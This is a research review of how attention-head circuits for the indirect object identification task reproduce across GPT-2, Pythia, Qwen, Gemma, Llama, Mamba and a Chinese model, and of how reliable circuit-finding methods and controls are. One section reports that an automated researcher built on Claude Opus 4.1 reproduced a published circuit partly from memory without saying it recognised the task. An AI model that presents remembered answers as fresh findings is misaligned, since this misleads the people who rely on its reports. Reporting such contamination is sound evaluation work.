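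The low logit differences are another problem. Pythia-160M's logit difference of 0.290 means that it gives the right name only 1.3 times the probability of the wrong one, whereas Dahiya and Blondin measured 3.790 in the same model. Venkatesh took the sentences from a public collection of 26 million. Either these sentences or the scoring must differ in some important way from the usual setup.

Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The study locates important heads but doesn't test what they do, so it can't show whether heads in Qwen2.5 have the roles known from GPT-2 small.

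### Circuit scores in four models

*MIB* compares methods for finding circuits in GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. All four models always give the correct name a higher probability than the other name in the prompt. When the answer can be any token, their accuracy is 92%, 99%, 83% and 71% respectively. Llama's accuracy is lowest because it more often continues with a word that is neither name.

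Each method ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark uses the ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It replaces the signals on all other connections with signals from a prompt that has a third name at S2. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a model *N* is then

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) ÷ (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every connection replaced. A circuit that matches the full model has *f* = 1. The main score is the area between *f* and 1 as the circuit grows from nothing to the whole model, so lower is better.

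| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP), third-name prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average outputs | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, learned replacement | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
| EAP-IG, blending the prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
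| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution to single neurons | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

A dash means the method needed too much time or memory. EAP-IG, the gradient-based search used on Pythia, does well on all four models, and its scores barely change on a private test set with new names and objects. Patching every connection in turn works extremely well on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen. *MIB* suggests this may be because the method is slow and was therefore run on fewer examples, or because effects measured one connection at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.

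The scores depend little on how small circuits perform. Half of the area comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections, and another 30% from those with 20% to 50%. A method could score about 0.01 even if every circuit with up to 1% of the connections (about 325 in GPT-2 small) failed completely.

A second score is the area under *f*, which is higher when a method finds components that help. The best results are 2.30 for GPT-2 small, 1.63 for Qwen, 3.20 for Gemma and 2.08 for Llama. Values above 1 mean the circuits often beat the full model. All four models therefore seem to have components that make the right answer less likely, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small, but the score doesn't show what they are.

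### What a circuit score leaves out

A good circuit score shows that some set of connections preserves the logit difference, but not that the model has name movers or S-inhibition heads. If Gemma used the shortcut suggested by Adhikari's tiny models, copying every name and suppressing the most recent one, a method that found the heads involved could get a perfect score even though none of those heads would control where another attends.

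Tigges et al. assigned those roles in Pythia by combining path patching with tests of what individual heads do. The benchmark's circuit scores don't include such tests.

*MIB* does examine head roles in a separate experiment, but only in GPT-2 small. It repeats the original study's test of the position and token signals in the four S-inhibition heads, using new prompts. The best linear fit for the logit difference is

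0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × token

with the signals coded as in the original study, where the weights were 2.31 and 0.99. Position therefore still has more than twice the effect of identity, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the original 15 templates. It is not evidence about Qwen, Gemma or Llama.

The new experiment also tested how well the two signals could be separated. The best split by whole heads assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the name's identity to head 8.10. Learned directions within the heads' outputs worked better than whole heads, but still left mean squared errors of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity. The typical error is therefore about 1.5, which is large compared with the fitted logit difference of 2.8 when both signals are intact, so the formula describes averages much better than single prompts.

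### English and Chinese models

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) made the best role-level comparison outside GPT-2 and Pythia. They translated the names and 15 IOI templates into Chinese and tested three models: BLOOM-560M, which is multilingual; GPT-2 small, which is mainly English; and CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same architecture and number of parameters as GPT-2 small.

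| Model | Language | Right name preferred | Right name is the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | English | 100% | 96% |
| BLOOM-560M | Chinese | 95% | 93% |
| GPT-2 small | English | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| CPM-distilled | Chinese | 84.5% | 57.5% |

Zhang and colleagues first used information flow routes to measure how often each head in BLOOM was active, with 50 examples in each language. Head activity on the English and Chinese versions correlated at 0.72, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an English past-tense task. This is weak evidence of a shared circuit, because the past-tense sentences also differ from the IOI sentences in wording and structure. In the benchmark, information flow routes ranked connections worse than chance on Gemma and Llama.

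Path patching and the original role tests provide better evidence. Using them, Zhang and colleagues found the familiar roles in BLOOM, filled by mostly the same heads in both languages. This shows that one model reuses its circuit across languages. The result also slightly widens the range of architectures tested, since BLOOM handles positions differently from GPT-2 and Pythia, by subtracting from attention a penalty that grows with distance.

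The comparison between GPT-2 small and CPM is more informative about universality, because the two models learned from different text in different languages. Both have duplicate token, induction, previous token, S-inhibition and name mover heads. CPM's name movers include 8.9 and 9.10, which copy the right name, while 11.7 copies both names. Disabling S-inhibition head 7.0 made the name movers promote both names instead of preferring the right one, as the original account predicts.

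The two circuits differ in which name's logit some heads lower. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the indirect object's name, while in CPM, a copy suppression head, 11.2, lowers the repeated name. These heads may still work in similar ways despite their different labels, since copy suppression also explains most of what the negative name movers do.

CPM's head 11.2 also reads from the duplicate token heads directly, bypassing the S-inhibition heads. The copy suppression heads in Pythia bypass them too, and head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium depends mostly on heads outside the main circuit. A second route to the answer, which suppresses the repeated name directly, may therefore be as common as the negative name movers that the original study described. Head 11.2 is in CPM's last layer, after two of its name movers, so it is another exception to the idea that suppression helps only when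 it comes before name moving.

CPM shows that the main roles can form without training on English text. But Zhang and colleagues chose IOI because the task is almost identical in the two languages, so their result may not hold for languages that mark the recipient differently. They also report no faithfulness score for the circuits, so it's unclear how much of CPM's performance the listed heads explain.

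### Attention patterns in OLMo and OLMoE

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about shared roles. Xu compared Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. In each model, Xu selected heads by where they attend, replaced each group's outputs with averages, and measured how often the right name was still the top token.

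| Group disabled | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five heads attending from END to the IO | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Five heads attending from END to the subject | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The numbers are changes in percentage points. Xu treats the last two groups as name movers and S-inhibition heads. A different group has the largest harmful effect in each model, and he concludes that the models differ in which type of attention pattern causes the answer.

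The choice of score accounts for part of this. OLMoE ranks the right name above the repeated one on 99.6% of prompts, but often ranks a word like "the" above both. Disabling a group of heads can therefore change accuracy by making names in general more or less likely. Disabling OLMoE's supposed S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference, which compares only the two names, from 3.95 to 0.95. Heads that attend to the subject thus matter in all three models.

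Xu's test also can't rule out name movers in Pythia-1B. Disabling all three name movers in GPT-2 small lowered its logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated, so by the same reasoning they would be dismissed too. When Xu disabled both END groups in Pythia-1B together, the logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so at least one group matters more than disabling it alone suggests.

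Choosing heads by their attention patterns alone can also miss important ones. Dahiya and Blondin found that head 11.0 was the most helpful one in Pythia-1B and that it attends from END to S2, but it isn't among the five heads that Xu chose for attending to the subject. The known circuit also doesn't easily explain the huge effect of disabling the previous token heads. They should act through induction heads, yet disabling the induction heads changed accuracy by only one point. The damage may come from losing something more general that these early heads do.

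Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of his prompts and concludes that it can't do the task. This conflicts with the original paper's 99.3% and the benchmark's 100%. He chose names that are single tokens in the other three models' tokenizers, and the mismatch with GPT-2's tokenizer might explain the low score. Either way, his claim that IOI first becomes reliable at about 1 billion parameters is wrong, because Pythia-160M also solves the task.

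### Role-level work on Llama, Gemma and Qwen

No one seems to have published a complete role-level analysis of IOI in a Llama, Gemma or Qwen model. In 2025, *MIB* left finding the S-inhibition heads in these families to future work. Li and Subramani extracted IOI circuits from all three families in 2026, but with automated methods that don't assign roles.

Researchers have traced head roles in these models for other tasks, so the models' size isn't the main obstacle. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition problems whose example answers are all off by one. It used path patching to find three groups of heads in Gemma-2 9B, and found the same groups in Llama-2 7B with small variations. Results for Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B were similar, though one group was weaker in Mistral. Head roles can therefore recur across recent model families, at least on that task.

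Results are less clear in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traced how models process whether a noun refers to something alive. The important heads in Llama 3.2 3B passed information along a fairly clear chain of positions. Gemma 3 4B had only two important heads, one of whose roles was hard to identify, and the important heads in Qwen 3 4B were even harder to interpret.

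Gemma-2 2B may have something like negative name movers. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used path patching to find a circuit for recalling an object from a description, and this circuit did better than the full model. Some heads outside the circuit must therefore suppress the right answer. The paper compares these heads to negative name movers, but the comparison is based on their effect in a task other than indirect object identification.

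A full analysis would need the same three rounds of patching as in GPT-2 medium and Pythia. The third round patches the values that S-inhibition heads read. With grouped-query attention, several heads share these values, so a researcher has to choose between patching a shared value, which changes every head in the group, and patching a separate copy for one head. Using a separate copy makes the result easier to compare with GPT-2 small.

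### How a Mamba layer works

Mamba is a recurrent model, which reads text one token at a time and updates a state of fixed size. An attention head can look back at every earlier token separately, but a Mamba layer has to recover earlier information from this state. For one channel of a layer, the update is

*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ*x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *c*ₜ · *h*ₜ + *d* *x*ₜ

where *x*ₜ is the input at token *t*, *h*ₜ the state and *y*ₜ the output, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The entries of *a*ₜ are below 1 and control how much of the old state remains. If one entry is 0.99 for ten tokens, 90% of what it stored is left, compared with 35% if it is 0.9. Because *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the current input, the layer can store a name and mostly ignore the words after it.

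Before this step, a short convolution mixes each token's input with those of the few tokens just before it. A Mamba layer can therefore move information between positions through the convolution over short distances and through the state over longer ones. As in a transformer, each layer adds its output to a residual stream.

### The task in Mamba

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a 370-million-parameter Mamba model with 48 layers, trained on the Pile. They found two-name prompts too simple to be informative and used three names instead. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the model has to complete a second sentence in which Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace. The answer is "Lucas", the only name that isn't repeated. The model gets about 96% of the three-name prompts right.

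The model has no heads to patch, so they treated whole layers as the senders and receivers. To change the connection from layer *i* to layer *j*, they subtracted layer *i*'s original output from layer *j*'s input and added layer *i*'s output on a changed prompt. This works because the residual stream is a sum, as in GPT-2. They also patched the convolution and the state inside a layer, one token position at a time.

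Replacing layer inputs and removing layers both indicated that layers 0 and 39 were important. To find out which layers move information between tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first replaced the convolution inputs in every layer with those from a changed prompt, so that no layer could carry information specific to the original prompt from one position to another. They then restored layers one at a time, choosing the most helpful each time, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set, and layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 0 was in only 18% of the sets, so it probably works mostly on each token separately.

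Layer 39 reads each name one position late, so in "Isaac, Lucas" it reads "Isaac" at the comma. To find out whether an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution causes this shift, the researchers separately patched the parts of the convolution that read the current token and the previous token. The part that reads the previous token carried the name, so the shift happens inside layer 39, though nobody knows why the model does this.

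In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found the same delay in a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. They changed the names in IOI prompts and patched the inputs to each layer's state. The logit difference changed only when they patched the token after a name. The delay is therefore not specific to one model or to the three-name prompts.

To test how layer 39 stores names, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged its inputs for each name at each of the five name positions. They then subtracted the average for the current name and added the average for another. This changed the answer to the new name more than 95% of the time, which is good evidence that the layer stores names approximately linearly.

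Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked much worse at the last two. Names at those two positions are repeats, so the model might be marking repeated names, as duplicate token heads do in GPT-2 small. But every name in the second sentence is a repeat, so the model could be marking the sentence instead. Putting a new name in the second sentence would separate the two explanations. In either case, an earlier layer must supply the mark, because layer 39's convolution doesn't reach far enough back to make it.

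Layer 39 writes its result almost entirely to the last position. In an automatically found circuit with 85.2% accuracy, removing all the layer's outputs at other positions lowered accuracy only to 83.8%. It is still unknown what the earlier layers do to the names and how the later layers turn the result into an answer.

### The same algorithm with different parts

A Mamba model can't have the same kinds of heads as the IOI circuit, but it could implement the same algorithm, meaning that it computes the same intermediate facts and uses them in the same way. Induction is the clearest example so far. In a transformer, a previous token head records A at the position of B, and an induction head later uses the record to find B. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that Mamba's layer 17 combines A and B in its convolution, one token after B, and stores the pair in its state. When A appears again, the model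 retrieves B. Both models store a pair and look it up by its first member, but Mamba makes the record without a separate head.

The two architectures also learn similar features. Wang, Ge and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features that each respond to a limited range of text. They matched each feature in Pythia-160M to the most similar one in Mamba. The average correlation was 0.74, almost as high as the 0.76 between two Pythia models with different seeds. Both models used the same tokenizer and training text, though, and models with similar features may still combine them differently.

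For IOI, the evidence for a shared algorithm is much less complete. Layer 39 resembles a name mover because it carries names to the last position, and repeated names take a different form, which may correspond to duplicate detection. But nobody has found the step that keeps the repeated names from becoming the answer, which the S-inhibition heads perform in GPT-2 small. The comparison therefore covers only the beginning and end of the algorithm.

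GPT-2 small and Mamba may really differ in how they use position. GPT-2 small relies more on where the repeated name first occurred than on which name it is, whereas at Mamba's layer 39 a name's average representation works whichever of the first three positions it comes from. Layer 39 may not store the position of the first mention, or other parts of the model may correct it when it is wrong. To test this without looking for heads, researchers could invert the position and the identity of the repeated name separately, patch each change into layer 39's state, and compare the effects on the logit difference with the weights of the two signals in GPT-2 small.

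## Tests of whether the methods find the same circuit

When two studies describe different circuits, either the models or the measurements may differ. Researchers can tell which by keeping the model fixed and changing the method. If one model yields different circuits for different prompts or search procedures, finding different circuits in two models is poor evidence that the models differ. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that two models share a circuit, because an analyst who expects name movers and S-inhibition heads may assign a new model's heads to those roles even when they fit badly.

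### Prompts that repeat both names

If the IOI circuit only discards repeated names, it should have no name left to output when both names occur twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tries such prompts on GPT-2 small. Its DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy" between the two clauses, so that Mary and John each occur twice. Its TripleIO prompts also insert "Mary sat on a bench", so the right name occurs three times and the wrong one twice.

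| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The numbers are average logit differences over 200 prompts of each type. The model gets worse as "Mary" is repeated more often, but on average it still favours the right name. Nainani and colleagues say it does so about 89% of the time on DoubleIO. They seem to have calculated that figure from the average logit difference (*e* to the power 2.12 is about 8.3, and 8.3 ÷ 9.3 is 89%) rather than by counting correct answers. Wang and colleagues counted errors on similar prompts and found that the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of them.

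The original circuit should fail on these prompts, but it scores higher than the full model on both types, and 2.6 times as high on TripleIO. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the knock-out procedure. The original circuit includes paths from S2 to the heads that detect repetition, but none from the second "Mary". Knocking out everything outside the circuit therefore removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated, so the S-inhibition heads can only steer the name movers away from "John". Nainani and colleagues call this effect, which doesn't occur in the full model, "S2 Hacking".

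The effect is clearest in head 8.6, an S-inhibition head. In the full model, it attends about equally to S2 and to the second "Mary". Inside the circuit, it gives S2 more than twice as much attention. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 strongly prefer S2 in both cases, which may be why the full model still does fairly well.

Nainani and colleagues then restored ten connections that carry information from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads. This brought the circuit's DoubleIO score down to 77% of the model's. For TripleIO they restored twenty connections, and the circuit reached 79%. They also repeated the path patching on the new prompts and found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads, and the same heads feeding them.

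They report that the new circuits reuse all 26 heads, and that the original connections make up 92% and 85% of those in the new circuits. Full reuse was partly guaranteed, because they started with the original circuit and only added to it. The repeated path patching is better evidence, since it could have found important new heads and did not.

It is still unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. Its logit difference on DoubleIO is 2.83 when "Mary" comes first and 1.20 when "John" does. Nainani and colleagues point to previous token head 2.2, which responds about twice as strongly to whichever name comes first. But on the published account of the circuit, this should lower the logit difference when "Mary" comes first, because head 2.2 would help the induction heads detect that "Mary" is repeated, which would steer the name movers away from the right answer.

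The model might instead suppress the most recent name before END, which is "John" in all of these prompts. This shortcut would also let a tiny two-head model solve the standard task. Prompts that mention "Mary" again after S2 would distinguish this explanation from the others.

The reproductions in GPT-2 medium and Pythia used prompts in which the right name occurs only once. S2 Hacking can't show up on such prompts because the knock-out has no second repetition to hide.

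### Different inputs, different circuits

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits imply different mechanisms. They used a copying task that relies on previous token and induction heads, two of the roles in the IOI circuit. The model sees six random words, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth.

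They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the Pile, and added a control condition that mixed all four. For each of the five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with between 70M and 1.4B parameters. They compared the resulting 75 circuits by the Jaccard similarity of their connections.

In Pythia-1.4B, the average similarity was 0.366 between circuits from different bands and only 0.385 between circuits from the same band. Across the five models, changing the band lowered the similarity by only 0.013 to 0.032. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from the extraction, which used a fresh sample of words each time. With only one circuit per band, this variation could be mistaken for a difference in how the model handles rare words.

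To find out whether the remaining difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared. They added the connections found in only one condition and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions ÷ gain on the connections' own condition

A transfer efficiency near 100% means that the connections help on all conditions, and one near 0% means that they help only on the condition where the search found them. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 on that condition and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The other four models had values from 81% to 96%. The connections are therefore mostly general-purpose rather than specialised.

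These connections help a lot when added to the shared ones, but the circuits don't need them. In every model above 70M, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strictly shared set lacked. Redundancy would explain this. If two routes carry the same information and either is enough, a search that removes connections one at a time can drop the first route it tests but must then keep the other. Small differences between prompts can change which route the search keeps.

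A finding of no specialisation is convincing only if the test can detect specialisation, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and recall a memorised pairing. Six of the ten models learned both rules and passed a separate check that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. In these six, circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated extractions of the same rule's circuit. Transfer efficiency was −0.056, so the test can detect a difference when one exists.

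Circuits transferred less evenly between frequency bands than these averages suggest. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rare words were somewhat larger. The model may still use one mechanism for all the bands, since a single extracted circuit may capture only part of it.

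The replacement signal also matters. Using average outputs as the replacement, instead of outputs from a changed prompt, gave a transfer efficiency of 66% in Pythia-1.4B, but the gains were small and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

They also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This is weak evidence about how the models found the answer, because the swap worked best in the last few layers, where the stream probably already contains the answer.

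A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99% across the three bands they could match for word length. They did not test IOI, but IOI prompts vary in similar ways, since names differ in frequency and studies use different name lists. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) found that different IOI templates lead to systematically different circuits in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues did not test whether each circuit also works on the other templates, so these differences could be superficial too.

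The same problem affects the evidence on turnover during training. Tigges et al. compared circuits from different checkpoints by Jaccard similarity, but part of the turnover they saw may be noise from the search. Extracting several circuits from one checkpoint, with fresh prompts each time, would show how much of it is noise. The numbers above can't be used to correct their results directly, because Tigges et al. used another search method and counted heads and MLPs instead of connections.

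### Path patching, ACDC and EAP-IG

Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted their circuits with ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), a 2023 method that automates repeated patching. ACDC starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output:

1. Replace the signal on one connection with the signal from a changed prompt.
2. Measure how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the original ones, using a standard measure called KL divergence.
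3. If the replacement increased the divergence by less than a threshold τ, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for every other connection, with the earlier removals still in place.

As printed, this rule requires the total divergence to stay below τ, but the experiments can't have used that version. For Pythia-160M, τ was 0.00063, yet the circuit used to choose that threshold ended with a divergence of 0.28. The threshold must apply to each removal separately, so a circuit can diverge far from the model after thousands of removals that each add less than τ.

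ACDC takes a lot of compute because it runs the model at least once for each connection, and Pythia-1.4B has 80,581 connections. The 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten each. EAP-IG takes far less compute because it needs only a few forward and backward passes.

Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test path patching. Three rounds of path patching over the 144 heads of Pythia-160M would take at most 432 measurements, compared with 11,467 for ACDC, but an analyst has to choose the receivers and interpret each round.

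ACDC and EAP-IG often disagreed:

| Model | Connections kept by ACDC | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy at the same size | Similarity of the two circuits | Size EAP-IG needed for half the model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 42% | 24% | 0.60 | 1.5 times |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 92% | 15% | 0.42 | 2 times |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 96% | 9% | 0.32 | 3 times |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 93% | 6% | 0.36 | 3 times |
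| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 88% | 2% | 0.28 | 5 times |

The last column is relative to the size of the ACDC circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that EAP-IG does badly because it ranks connections independently, so the top-ranked connections may not form complete paths.

This looks inconsistent with *MIB*, where EAP-IG was among the best methods for IOI in all four models. But *MIB* scored only the logit difference, and mostly on larger circuits. In the copying test, the circuit had to rank the right word above every other word in the vocabulary, with as little as 2.8% of the connections. EAP-IG may find connections that favour one name over another, but not enough of them to produce the answer.

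The two methods led to the same conclusion about word frequency, although they did not agree on the connections. At every size, EAP-IG circuits were at most 4.6 percentage points more accurate on their own condition than on the others.

The choice of settings also affects which heads are found on IOI itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues in which each combination of replacement signal and score yielded a different, incomplete subset of the known IOI heads.

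The ACDC circuits also show less about how heads are connected than path patching does. The count of 11,467 connections for Pythia-160M is only possible if each head has a single input, so these circuits can't show whether an earlier head changes where a later head, such as a name mover, attends or what it copies. ACDC can separate the query, key and value inputs, but that would raise the number of connections to test to 32,347. Each connection is also kept or removed at all positions in the prompt at once, whereas the IOI roles depend on whether a head acts at S2 or END.

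Scoring can also hide missing connections, because a list of heads can get a nearly perfect score even when the account of how they are connected is very incomplete. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections shared by all five conditions gave about 12% accuracy on their own. Leaving on every outgoing connection of the same heads and MLPs raised accuracy by 85 percentage points.

### Random controls that are not all alike

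To show that particular heads matter, researchers usually compare the effect of disabling them with that of disabling random heads. Yongzhong Xu warns about this control in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. On artificial induction prompts, 11 heads in Pythia-1B gave the correct token at least ten times as much attention as a uniform baseline would. When Xu disabled them, accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero. Disabling 11 random heads from the same layers instead should have changed accuracy little, but it rose to 36.05%.

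Eight more random sets averaged 8.02%, ranging from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu tried several more ablations and could not find a consistent cause. He might have concluded that almost any heads in those layers were necessary for induction if he had drawn only the set with the lowest result, or that ordinary heads suppress induction if he had drawn only the one with the highest.

Xu recommends at least five random sets when the control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small. Stopping after one small effect is risky, because other sets could still have large effects. The first Pythia-1B set could easily have given a result near 4%, and there would then have been no reason to draw more. In OLMo 1B, eight sets all gave between 0.75% and 1.95%, against 1.00% with no heads disabled. One set would have been enough there, but this was clear only after testing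 the other seven.

The test may be unusually fragile because Pythia-1B almost always fails it to begin with. Baseline scores on IOI are much higher, so its controls could be steadier. Still, comparing against 200 alternative sets of heads, as Dahiya and Blondin did, is better than comparing against a single random draw.

Random heads also need to come from the same layers as the heads being tested. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model from six random seeds on simple stories mixed with a code-word recall task. In one run, disabling four heads in layer 0 cut recall from 84% to 15%, while disabling other heads in that layer had little effect. In another run, his method picked out four heads in layers 6 and 7, and disabling them cut recall from 53% to 27%.

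Disabling the first run's four layer 0 heads in the second run cut recall to 25%, and Xu concludes that both runs use these heads. But the random heads disabled for comparison in the second run came only from layers 6 and 7. Head numbers don't correspond between seeds, so perhaps disabling any four heads in layer 0 would have done similar damage. Disabling a few random sets of four heads from that layer would test this.

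### Published circuits as an answer key

When researchers grade a new analysis against a published circuit, they assume that the published labels are right and that the analysis was done without prior knowledge of them. Haklay and colleagues found problems with both assumptions when they tested an automated researcher built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic.

The system received 20 prompts and the heads of a known circuit. For each head, it could inspect attention patterns, translate the head's output into token predictions and patch activations, including on prompts it wrote. It then described the head's role and grouped similar heads. Another model, GPT-5, matched each description to one from the original study. The test covered six circuits, including IOI in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

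The system's descriptions often matched the published ones, though rarely all of them. A simpler version that received a fixed set of results and could not choose experiments did about as well. A score based only on the final description does not reward testing that description on new prompts.

Parts of the set-up made agreement easier. The system was given the circuit's heads and the position to study for each one. It also grouped heads separately at each position. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, only previous token heads act at S1+1, so position alone is enough to put them in their own group. GPT-5 had to choose one of the published descriptions, so even a description that fitted none of them could be matched to one.

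Memorisation was a more serious problem. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it correctly listed all the main name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous token heads. It also listed the three duplicate token heads, plus two incorrect ones. GPT-5 had also memorised parts of the circuit, but mixed up several roles.

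This was hard to notice from the analyses because Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly used different terms from the original paper and got some heads wrong. On another circuit, which tracks the box each object is in, Claude did not recognise the published work but guessed a broadly similar mechanism from one example. Correct answers can therefore come from informed guessing as well as memory.

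To test whether Claude used the evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled copy:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

Performance changed little at low values of α and fell substantially above 0.7, so memory can't explain all of Claude's performance. The good performance at lower values doesn't show that Claude relied on memory, because the real pattern may still have been visible. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the right name, the name still gets at least 40% at α = 0.5, while the shuffled half of the attention usually lands on different words in different prompts. The pattern would be visible after a few examples.

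A cleaner test would renumber the heads within each layer and move their weights accordingly. The model would behave exactly as before, but a remembered fact about head 9.9 would apply to the wrong head. Retrained GPT-2 models would also work, as long as nobody has published their circuits. The Pythia-160M circuit will become less useful for such tests because Haklay and colleagues published the full list of heads and roles, which future models may learn from.

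The reference labels are also uncertain. Head 2.6 in Pythia-160M is labelled a previous token head, but the label is doubtful enough that a result contradicting it might be correct. The box-tracking circuit in a Llama model has similar problems. Its largest group contains 40 heads that are supposed to fetch the right object. In 500 examples, one of these heads attended most strongly to that object only 2% of the time. Another head's output most favoured a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of cases.

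Haklay and colleagues' weight-swapping test checks groupings without relying on published labels. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, groupings closer to the published one tended to score better, with a rank correlation of 0.74. In Pythia-160M, the correlation was 0.03, and the best automated grouping scored 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the published groups.

This doesn't show that the automated grouping is right, since 0.15 is the best of many attempts. The published Pythia groups are also at a disadvantage because four of the seven contain only one head, and the score conventionally counts such a head as zero. But agreement with the published labels is a less reliable standard for Pythia-160M than for GPT-2 small.

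Knowing the seven roles in advance can also influence how human analysts label attention heads, especially when thresholds are as lenient as in the Pythia study.

### What a convincing reproduction would report

| Check | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Scores on prompts that repeat both names, for the model and the circuit | A knock-out that hides one of the repetitions, so that the circuit beats the model |
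| At least three extractions, each with fresh prompts | Differences between circuits that come from the search |
| Each circuit's accuracy on the other circuit's prompts | Different connections that do the same job |
| The same tests on a model with two known mechanisms | A method that would miss a real difference |
| Separate scores for the chosen heads and the chosen connections | A good score that depends on connections outside the circuit |
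| Patching of query, key and value inputs separately, at named positions | Heads with the right roles but different wiring |
| At least five random sets of heads from the same layers, with the full range of results | A control that happens to be unusually harmful or helpful |
| Descriptions of heads written without seeing the published roles, with "none of these" as an option | Labels that come from memory or expectation |

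The transfer check needs adapting when the two circuits are in different models, because a circuit from GPT-2 small can't run inside Pythia. Researchers can instead make the same change in both models, such as reversing the position signal but not the name's identity, and compare the effects on the name movers and the logit difference. They would first need to repeat the test on several sets of prompts in each model to learn how much the result varies within a single model.

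Most of these checks are practical for a model the size of Pythia-160M. ACDC takes the most compute, at roughly ten GPU-hours per circuit on average, but EAP-IG can do the repeated extractions, as long as path patching then confirms the connections that matter. For larger models, it makes sense to start with the two-name prompts and the random controls, which take the least compute because neither requires a new search.
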